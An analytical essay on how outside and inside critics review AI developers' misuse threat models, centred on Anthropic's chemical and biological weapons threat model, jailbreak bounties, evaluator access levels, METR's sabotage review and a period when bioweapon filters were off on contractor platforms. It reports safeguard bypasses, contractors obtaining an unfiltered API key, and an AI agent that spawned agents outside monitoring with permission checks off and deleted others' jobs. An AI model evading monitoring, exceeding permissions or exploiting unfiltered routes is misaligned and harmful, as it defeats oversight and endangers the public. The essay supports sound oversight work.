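# How independence and access shape what outside and inside critics find in AI developers' misuse threat models

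## What a misuse threat model assumes and who challenges it

A misuse threat model is an AI developer's account of who could use its AI to cause serious harm, by what steps, and what now prevents it. Companies that build the most capable AI models write them for dangers like biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rely on them to decide how strongly to protect a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, links threat models to protections through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. If the company underrates a danger in its threat model, it may release a model with too little protection, and if it overrates one, it blocks a lot of legitimate biology work.

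Misuse threat models are easy to get wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature and finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The people who write a threat model also usually work for the company that wants to sell the AI model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the same firm competes on capability and market position while judging when its own product is too risky to release. Other people inside and outside the developer therefore check these threat models, and what they find depends largely on what they are allowed to see and how independent they are of the developer.

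### Five premises of one threat model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a threat model for what the company calls non-novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. In this scenario, an individual or small group with limited resources uses an AI model to obtain such a weapon. Anthropic gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential, and concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this area is "very low but not negligible". A separate part of the report covers new weapons and better-resourced teams.

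Anthropic does not number the premises on which that conclusion depends, but its argument divides fairly naturally into five.

In its threat model, Anthropic assumes that attackers are people who attempt mass murder with modest means, and its wording elsewhere suggests someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree. It also assumes that these people will want the kinds of help its safeguards block. The company admits that it is unsure about real attackers' characteristics and skill. This matters because a somewhat more skilled attacker would need less from the AI model and might get it in a shorter conversation.

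The threat model also assumes that the actor mostly lacks expertise. Anthropic thinks a sufficiently capable model could provide much more help than the public internet and raise novices to the level of experts. It leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of the analysis because those are limited by access to materials, whereas knowledge can greatly speed up chemical and biological work. But experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, meaning the practical skill of turning theory into results. If that skill is the main barrier, written advice helps a novice less than Anthropic fears.

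Experiments can partly measure how much help the AI model provides. Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Every participant still made critical errors. The 63% had a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points, so if the control score is held fixed, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.0 to about 3.0, either below or above the threshold.

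Two further gaps separate that trial from the conclusion. Anthropic ran it on Opus 4 and did not repeat it on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models whose need for protection is in doubt, and gives strong models the stronger safeguards without running a trial. A two-day plan on paper is also a proxy, and Anthropic says it is hard to infer from such results how much help a real attacker would receive over a project lasting months.

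Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks if not months. It calls this its core assumption and uses it to derive the next premise, about which routes to the model the safeguards must cover.

The main safeguard is a set of classifier guards, which are filters that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous material. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past such protections. If an attacker needs months of help, a jailbreak that works only once or garbles the model's answers is of little use. Anthropic therefore worries chiefly about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and leave the model's ability intact. It knew of none that had been publicly available in the preceding six months or more, so it rated this route as rare. It also considered attackers who find a jailbreak privately,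 buy one, abuse an exemption from the filters, or steal the model itself. One item on the list is blacked out. The list omitted the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) later described how the filters were off on those platforms.

The premises depend on one another. If a novice could get a detailed plan from one long session and carry it out alone, brief and imperfect jailbreaks would matter after all. Anthropic acknowledges this and says its filters aim to block short exchanges too, but it is less confident in them in that case. It also says it is not in a position to judge confidently whether a novice could succeed this way.

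Finally, a threat model includes the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic draws this threshold at AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. Measurement alone can't settle what counts as "significantly". In the two-day trial, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic left it under its ordinary protections. Opus 4 also fell short of 2.8, but Anthropic cautiously gave it the stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it judged it could no longer rule out the need for them. The threshold is therefore partly a decision, which the company can revise. By August 2026, The Next Web reported, Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

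### Doubting the premises and attacking the model

People in AI mostly use "red teaming" to mean attacking the AI model itself with hostile prompts to see what it can be made to produce, rather than questioning premises like these. Such attacks are best called model red-teaming. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations red-team generative AI, workers at firms that test other companies' systems described standing in for malicious hackers to find flaws. Red teaming began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue, with regret, that in generative AI it has shrunk to a hunt for flaws in individual models.

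Anthropic's bug bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it averaged more than a hundred active hackers a month from May 2025. Participants try to get past the filters on eight harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies. A hacker who succeeds has found a weakness in the filters and some evidence against the claim that good jailbreaks are rare. But however many hackers take part, the task gives them no reason to examine whether a novice needs months of guidance, or whether some other route to the model has no filters.

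A red cell, by contrast, is a group asked to challenge the argument behind a plan or assessment, in this case a threat model. The closest term developers use is "holistic review", as set out by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers. A holistic reviewer traces the reasoning from evidence to safety claim and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum's list of common faults includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence and being overconfident about what attackers cannot do. A reviewer could fairly check the premise that publicly known jailbreaks are rare for both faults. The two activities can inform each other, since a successful attack on a model may show that a premise is wrong.

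### Four kinds of challenger

A challenger is any person or body that criticises a threat model, whether or not anyone asked them to. Challengers come in four main kinds.

Internal teams are made up of the developer's own employees, whose job is to question their colleagues' work. For example, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models alongside two reviews, one by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from outside the company.

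METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did the outside review. It is a typical contracted evaluator, meaning an outside body that examines a developer's model or assessment by agreement with the developer, whether or not it is paid. Its reviews of Anthropic's work have dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they illustrate the arrangement but don't bear on the weapons premises. They can be blunt: METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of the February report, says the overall argument missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

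Government institutes test models on behalf of a state. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) prioritizes chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks in its misuse testing. These institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

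Academic and other unaffiliated reviewers, who have no agreement with the developer, work mainly from what it publishes and from products anyone can use. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on that kind of public material.

### Access and independence

Access is what a challenger may see or use, and it comes in four kinds.

The most familiar kind of access is to the AI model itself. It can range from asking questions through the ordinary product to much deeper access. When Deloitte's specialists spent three days probing Claude for help with known biological weapons, they had both the standard version and a "helpful-only" version. The helpful-only version was trained without the usual refusals, so it shows more of what the model could do if its protections failed.

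Another kind of access is to internal documents, such as test reports and risk assessments, and to the thresholds at which the company would act. Most readers of Anthropic's reports see a redacted version. METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and a draft of the internal team's review of that report.

Reviewers with access to staff can get their questions answered. In that sabotage review, Anthropic responded to more than two dozen questions from METR (2026) about specific parts of the report. From such answers, reviewers can learn that a confident claim rests on one test or none.

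A challenger needs to know how the filters are deployed as well as how well they work, including which products run them, who holds an exemption, and what the company logs. Anthropic disclosed in February that one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifier guards, and that a few hundred other users also had exemptions, not counting those on a separate version for people with US security clearances.

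Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add time to the list in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A shortage of time limits the use a challenger can make of everything else on the list. For example, someone with three days to read a thick file of internal results will get little from it.

Independence is freedom from the developer, and it has five parts.

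An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if no fee depends on the verdict. Auditors in other industries often become concerned when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI evaluators can stay under such a limit because there are so few leading AI companies to work for.

Organisational independence concerns who can promote, reassign or dismiss the challenger. A company's internal audit unit may be quite separate from the product teams but still report to the same chief executive, so Brundage and colleagues do not consider such units, on their own, independent enough to reassure outsiders.

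The bounty hackers may use any trick they like, but Anthropic picked the eight questions they work on, so their freedom doesn't extend to the threat model.

Critics who are free to publish can share their findings with people outside the company. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report, one on the text as it first received it and one allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers refer to the original. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could have reached the same view but told only the company.

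Habits of thought are the hardest to check because no contract records them. Anthropic developed its views on weapons by consulting experts from Deloitte and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Deloitte also graded the two-day trial, and SecureBio supplied some of the other tests. Both may well be scrupulous, but people who helped frame a threat model are not the most likely to notice that its framing is wrong, whether or not they are paid.

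A critic's access and independence can vary separately. Anthropic gives its internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it cuts from the public version of its risk reports, so an employee on that team may see nearly everything but be unable to publish anything without the company's consent. A microbiology professor can write that a single long conversation would be enough to help a novice, and no one at Anthropic can stop her, but she can't read the redacted item on the list of routes or find out which products run without filters. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that companies' own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts but often lack the access to judge the risk.

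Most challengers fall somewhere between the employee and the professor. They can gain independence without losing access, or access without losing independence, but having one doesn't guarantee the other. UK AISI doesn't need a developer's fees to survive, yet it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

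## How access limits the flaws a challenger can see

A challenger gets a flaw in a threat model corrected only if the flaw is visible to them, they look for it and report it, and someone who can change the threat model acts on the report.

Access determines which flaws a challenger can see, while independence mostly affects whether they look for those flaws and how they report them. People who share a developer's assumptions seldom think to question them, and people who depend on the developer may report a finding more mildly than the evidence warrants. Whether anyone acts on a finding depends largely on the challenger's standing, meaning how much weight the company's decision-makers give to that person's views. These effects overlap somewhat, since a developer may, for example, grant access only to people who agree to keep quiet about what they see.

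### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the four steps combine and aren't estimates for any real company.

Suppose a threat model contains two flaws. Flaw A is a hidden route through one of the developer's internal tools, which runs without filters and isn't mentioned in any public document. Flaw B is a weak assumption that the developer has published and defended, such as that a novice would need months of guidance. An insider from the company's challenge team and an outsider with only public documents both examine the threat model. Each number below is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did. Multiplying across a row gives the chance that the challenger gets the flaw corrected.

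| Flaw and challenger | Visible | Looked for | Reported | Acted on | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden route: insider | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| A, hidden route: outsider | 0 | any | any | any | 0 |
| B, weak assumption: insider | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| B, weak assumption: outsider | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The insider can see most, but not all, of the company. An unfiltered tool is an ordinary engineering fault, so the insider is twice as likely to look for one as to question something colleagues take for granted. The outsider can publish anything, but the company can ignore it.

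The outsider cannot see the hidden route, so an open mind and freedom to publish do not help get it corrected. Both challengers can read the weak assumption, so access gives neither an advantage there. The company is 2.7 times as likely to act on the insider's report, but the outsider is 3.5 times as likely to look for the flaw and 1.7 times as likely to report it. Overall, the outsider is about twice as likely to get the assumption corrected. If the company acted on only one outside report in ten, the outsider's chance would fall from 0.21 to 0.07, and the insider would be ahead on both flaws.

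Suppose the company gives the outsider access to its files, so that the outsider is as likely as the insider to see the hidden route. The outsider's chance of getting it corrected rises from 0 to 0.17, slightly higher than the insider's. If the company attached conditions to that access that halved the chance of a candid report, the outsider's chance would drop to 0.08.

Adding challengers helps less if they tend to fail for the same reason. If five insiders had unrelated chances of getting the weak assumption corrected, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time. But colleagues who learned the threat model from the same experts will probably either all doubt the assumption or all accept it. If there is a 0.2 chance that the whole team doubts it, the five together have only a 0.19 chance of getting it corrected, and adding more insiders can't raise that above 0.2. One insider and one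 outsider whose blind spots are unrelated have a 0.29 chance. These figures overstate the chances, because they assume the company decides independently on each report. Outsiders who rely on public documents all miss the hidden route for the same reason, so even a hundred of them have no chance of finding it.

Anthropic's contractor platforms are a real example of a hidden route. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so finding the traffic later required going back to the raw transcripts. Readers of the February report could not have spotted this, but Anthropic's staff could have. They didn't for eleven months, which suggests that nobody looked.

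Outside critics can find weak arguments in public documents. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) assesses Anthropic's conclusion that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. From public evidence, the reviewers could tell that the conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures, such as poor strategic judgement, in exercises with human testers. They could also tell that the newest automated test they knew of for this threshold came from an earlier model's documentation. They would have needed the transcripts to check whether the testers had judged the model fairly.

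### What it would take to test each premise

The five premises of Anthropic's weapons threat model differ a lot in how much a challenger can do from outside.

| Premise | What a public reader can examine | What more access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have modest means and want help that the filters block | The history of attacks and research on the people behind them | Records of attempted misuse and the developer's threat intelligence |
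| Attackers mostly lack expertise | Evidence from biologists about tacit knowledge | Little, apart from the AI model itself for laboratory studies |
| The model gives a certain amount of help | Published averages, margins of error and thresholds | A version without refusals, the graded plans, the marking scheme, and time for a new trial |
| Attackers need months of help, and the safeguards cover the routes to it | The argument about months of help | Exemptions, unfiltered products, and the dates of jailbreaks and repairs |
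| The threshold is in the right place | Its wording and the 2.8 ratio | Internal documents and staff who can explain the choice of 2.8 |

The two premises about attackers depend mainly on knowledge that no AI company owns. A microbiologist who has watched students fail at routine laboratory work has better evidence about tacit knowledge than someone with access to an unreleased model. For these premises, the developer gains more from finding people with the right expertise and different assumptions than from sharing its files.

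The trial measuring how much the model helps is much harder to check from outside. A reader can work out that the margin of error includes values on both sides of the threshold, but can't tell whether a stricter marking scheme would have changed the ratio or whether the participants used the model well. Poor use would make the model look less helpful than it is. Checking these possibilities requires the participants' conversations and plans, or a model without refusals and enough time to rerun the trial.

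A challenger testing the premise about routes most needs facts about deployment. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most about one day in five to ten. In February it still knew of none, but it admitted that jailbreaks it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it didn't publish how long. With the dates each jailbreak was found and fixed, a challenger could work out how often a working one existed, whether or not the public knew about it.

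Anthropic also pays threat intelligence firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks. The firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic concedes that this may only be because they failed to get into the right ones. A challenger who knew where the firms had looked could judge how much weight to give that result. Anthropic also blacked out a subsection on its safeguards and one item on its list of routes, so a public reader can't be sure which safeguards the argument includes.

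Anyone can dispute the threshold's wording, but a challenger who wants to know whether the number 2.8 came from a risk analysis or a rough agreement in a meeting has to ask the people who chose it.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to use both.

At AL1, evaluators can question the model before release and read its answers (black-box access). They also get a version that doesn't refuse requests, can read the model's written reasoning, and can switch off its safety filters. The developer gives them basic facts, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and how well the filters perform.

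AL2 also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. They can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word and how the filters respond to a prompt, and the developer describes its own testing methods in detail. This is called grey-box access because it reveals some of the model's workings.

AL3 is white-box access, which lets evaluators inspect and alter the model's internal computations and test the filters separately. They also receive full internal test reports, transcripts and the rules on which employees can access what. Charnock and colleagues set at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. As of January 2026, they found no sign that any outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose developer doesn't release it for download. They think the leading companies could clearly provide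 AL2.

More access helps evaluators avoid both false positives and false negatives. In a false negative, the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, because it is refusing, or because the evaluator prompted it badly, and these can look identical from the answers alone. The model's written reasoning can show that it was refusing, and fine-tuning can remove its reluctance. Access to the model's output probabilities helps evaluators detect rare answers. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who asks a hundred times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities can estimate the odds directly.

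In a false positive, the evaluator overrates the danger, for example because a lucky run looked like an ability or a flaw in the test raised the score. An evaluator with more time can repeat the test, and one with more information about how the developer ran it may find the flaw.

One kind of access seldom makes up for the lack of another. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with only black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even with the full training data. Some kinds of access can partly replace others. For example, an evaluator who can see probabilities needs fewer samples, which saves some time. Extra time can also make the findings less relevant, because the developer may keep changing the model over those 20 days and release something rather different from what the evaluator tested.

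Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that looking inside a model can reveal harmful abilities whatever setting the model runs in. This helps a challenger test the premise about how much help the model gives, but not the premise about routes, which depends entirely on the setting (who gets the model, through which product, and with which filters on).

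The three access levels share this bias towards testing the model. None expressly includes a list of exemption holders or of products that run without filters. The closest item is the internal access rules, which appear only at AL3. An evaluator could therefore have what Charnock and colleagues define as state-of-the-art access and still not know about something like the contractor platforms.

### What access costs in security

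Developers have security reasons for limiting access, separate from any wish to avoid criticism. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present a matrix that matches kinds of access with ways things can go wrong, such as theft of the model or accidental exposure. They rate a danger high if an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, medium if the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

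Permission to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest kind of access, with a high risk of tampering, of bypassed safeguards, and of access that continues after the evaluation ends. Permission only to read the internals is rated high risk for theft, because an intruder could copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Simply questioning the model is rated high risk for jailbreaks, though its overall risk is among the lowest.

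Results and other evaluation data, a group in which Hurel and colleagues include threat models, also rank near the bottom for overall risk. Their one high rating is for accidental exposure. The matrix gives a low rating to the danger that threat models could help attackers choose targets, which seems too low for a document that lists the unfiltered routes to a model. Still, Hurel and colleagues put threat models in AL3, the deepest access level, alongside full training data, which is awkward for a challenger who wants to test the reasoning. Letting someone read a threat model in a supervised room is much less risky than letting them modify the AI model, and it would help more in testing most of the premises.

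Accidental exposure does happen. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Many of the other dangers in the matrix are less certain. Hurel and colleagues say that some are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. These industry ties are a reason for some caution about how they weigh a developer's secrets, although they argue against blanket restrictions.

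Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising them takes staff time that a developer may not be able to spare. They think companies can manage most of these problems with measures already used in other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of which files an evaluator opened, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after incidents in outside test environments, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

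Some of these protections also give the developer a say in when and how a challenger speaks. Hurel and colleagues recommend disclosure agreements and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. These rules are sensible for dangerous information. In the worked example, though, granting access on these terms would raise the chance that a flaw is visible and might lower the chance that anyone reports it plainly.

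### What private information changed in one review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows in unusual detail what happens when an outside reviewer sees private material. The report METR reviewed covers misalignment (the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on harmful aims of its own), not misuse.

The small METR team had the unredacted report, including five passages that public readers don't see, and a draft of the internal team's review. It could also contact Anthropic's staff directly through a shared chat channel and comments on the document.

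The redacted passages "did not have a large influence" on METR's overall conclusions. Anthropic had withheld four of them to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought some information from one passage could safely have been made public.

Anthropic's answers to METR's questions, of which there were at least two dozen, changed METR's assessment more. METR had objected that Anthropic gave too little information about whether its training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared the results of its automated scans of those tasks, disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and said staff had done a basic check of that 4%. METR downgraded the objection from significant to minor. It dropped another objection after Anthropic explained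 why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier ones.

A sceptic could read this as friendly contact with the company making the reviewer lenient, and public readers can't rule that out because they can't see the explanations. But the same correspondence also counted against Anthropic, because private details about how training had changed since Opus 4.5 supported METR's view that the older model's good behaviour was weak evidence about the new one.

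METR also learned that Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests how well a model can carry out a hidden side task, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6's score was probably too high. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model but slightly raised its expectation that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR could not have learned this about the quality of Anthropic's testing from published scores alone.

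Reviewers with access can still disagree with the developer. METR again had non-public material for its later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and it found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Its main objections to Anthropic's reasoning needed little private information. One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. Another was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first answered differently and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. An outside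 critic could have made the same point, because the public documentation for Opus 4.6 disclosed the changed answers.

Besides having information, METR had an advantage over the professor because it could raise objections with the people writing the report. It sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. The revisions led METR to remove two significant objections and six minor ones. However, they improved only the written argument, which doesn't by itself make a model safer.

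Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication and, at that stage, to veto it. It didn't use the veto, but METR reworded the minor objection about training changes to reveal less of what it had learned. Public readers can see METR's objection but not all of the facts that support it.

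## Internal challenge teams

The main advantage of an internal challenge team is that its members can look up facts that METR had to ask Anthropic for. The main drawback is that the company picks the questions, hears the answers first and decides whether to share them.

### How Anthropic reviews its own risk reports

Anthropic publishes its threat models in risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets out how to produce a report. Staff who know the subject assess the risk and write a draft. Colleagues then comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers.

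Anthropic's decision-makers send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. An internal critic's objections therefore reach people above the chief executive only after the decision. The exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models are already dangerous, in which case the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the comments.

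Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic (2025) asked the team whether the cuts planned for the public version were justified, and edited the report in response to the reviews it received. Anthropic described a similar arrangement in a later report. However, the pilot review deals with harm that a model might do on its own initiative, not with people who misuse it. Someone good at spotting a deceptive model may not know the details needed to assess misuse, such as which contractors use which software.

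Anthropic also relies on a wider group of employees to object if the public version of its report leaves out too much. Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular security clearance. Under the July version of its policy, at least 200 employees get the unredacted report, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. But the policy doesn't require the 200 to include people who run the systems the report describes, or assign any of them to look for errors.

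Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets quarterly updates. A revised procedure published in March (Anthropic, 2026) also lets staff make informal inquiries. This matters because a gap in a threat model often isn't an obvious breach, and an engineer who notices something odd about a setting may only have a question.

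OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have internal review bodies, though these are closer to approval committees than to red cells. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework leaves the review of the company's response plans to governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Such committees can reject weak arguments but are less well placed to notice missing facts, because they mostly work from evidence that other staff have gathered.

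### Eleven months without filters

Everyone can miss a fact that a report leaves out, as happened with the contractor platforms missing from Anthropic's February report. Anthropic uses the contractors' ratings to train its models. In May 2025, it released its first models with filters to block biological weapons content, but those filters didn't run on any of the platforms' traffic until April 2026.

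The cause was a flag, or request setting, that Anthropic intended for internal use only. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report disclosing the problem, stresses that nothing reached a reviewer because the flag also switched off logging.

About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. The Next Web reports that the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only grade fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the modestly resourced attackers in its threat model. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming job, which consists of asking the model for harmful things, would have been enough.

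That is nearly five times the number of exemptions from the filters that Anthropic had disclosed in February.

It is not clear who found the gap. The Next Web, rud.is and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's long section-by-section commentary, do not name a person or a method. Also in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use the models directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Given the timing, staff investigating that incident could easily have come across the flag, but this is a guess.

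Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the human side had typed in the raw transcripts from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either a good or a bad purpose.

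This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, but much less so about the attacker Anthropic describes, who takes a red-teaming job. That attacker's transcripts would be among the 378 from red-teaming exercises, of which staff read 30, or about 8%. If five of the 378 had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Even then, the reader would have had to tell a sincere request for a weapon from a paid imitation of one, which may not be possible from the text.

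Anthropic's other reason for thinking the eleven months without filters did little harm is that the conversations were mostly short, and it assumes a would-be attacker needs sustained help. That assumption is central to its threat model and also supports its claim that brief jailbreaks matter little. If the assumption is wrong, both claims are weaker. thezvi doubts it because an attacker may be stuck on just one or two points, which a single conversation might resolve.

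The average contractor produced more than 2,600 exchanges, so someone patient could also have spread a long project over many short conversations. According to rud.is, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because the requests in a weapons project can look harmless one at a time and suspicious only in sequence. If the search judged each transcript separately, it would have had the same problem.

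Anthropic didn't claim that the search settled the matter. It now says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. This last point is probably the most important, and thezvi agrees. The blogger adds that if someone claimed to have got around the filters, there would be a good chance that they had found an unfiltered route rather than a clever jailbreak.

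### Why staff could see the gap and didn't

Outsiders couldn't have found this flaw. Even the contractors, who might have noticed that nothing ever blocked them, couldn't have known that they should have been blocked. Finding the flaw required knowing a fact about Anthropic's own systems and knowing that this fact contradicted the threat model.

Many employees could have found out that the filters were off. If Anthropic still followed its earlier rule in February, every employee with regular clearance could also read the unredacted report, presumably including some who worked on the feedback platforms. The filters had been off for about nine months by then, and they stayed off until April.

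The way people review documents probably explains part of this. A careful reviewer of the February report would have checked whether the safeguards held for each route to the model that it listed. The platforms weren't on the list, so there was no argument about them to check. Noticing that a list is incomplete takes a different kind of effort from checking its entries, and a reviewer who has only the document may have nothing to compare the list with.

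The missing records made things worse. An absence of alerts is mildly good news when a system logs what its filters catch. Without those logs it meant nothing, but it looked the same. If the filters had recorded even the 1,197 transcripts that the later search flagged, reviewers would have received three or four alerts a day from the platforms, and someone would presumably have asked why those conversations had gone through.

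Nothing visibly went wrong, either. In another incident in the August report, an employee's AI agent started further agents on a sensitive computing cluster, where they ran outside Anthropic's monitoring and with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs, apparently by mistake. A contractor quietly asking about pathogens would not have caused that kind of disruption.

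Several of Anthropic's other failures went unnoticed for long periods. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data failed for several generations of models, which Anthropic blames partly on poor communication between teams. The company also reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real websites. thezvi notes that it began this review only after trouble at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complains that Anthropic hasn't fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk.

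That question applies to the contractor platforms too. If no employee noticed the flag, Anthropic needs people who actively look for such problems. If an employee asked about it and got no answer, hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much, because Anthropic needs people who listen when employees raise concerns. The published accounts of the August report don't establish which happened.

A check that started from the systems instead of the document would have had a decent chance of finding the unfiltered traffic. Staff could compare the number of requests that reached the protected models in a week with the number the filters examined, and investigate the difference. With 400,000 unfiltered exchanges a day, it would have been hard to miss. Or they could set the filters to block a harmless test phrase, send it through every product and internal tool, and see where it gets an answer. These checks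 require little independence of mind, but they do require permission to look at everything and a manager willing to spend staff time on a problem that nobody has reported.

### A review written by Claude

For the August report, Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

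The review begins by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It calls the section it covers, on misalignment, candid and largely faithful, but finds one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It says that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which Anthropic's argument relies, had failed repeatedly, and that some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data. It also criticizes Anthropic for redacting the whole account of an incident, which it ranks among the most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have published a less specific version.

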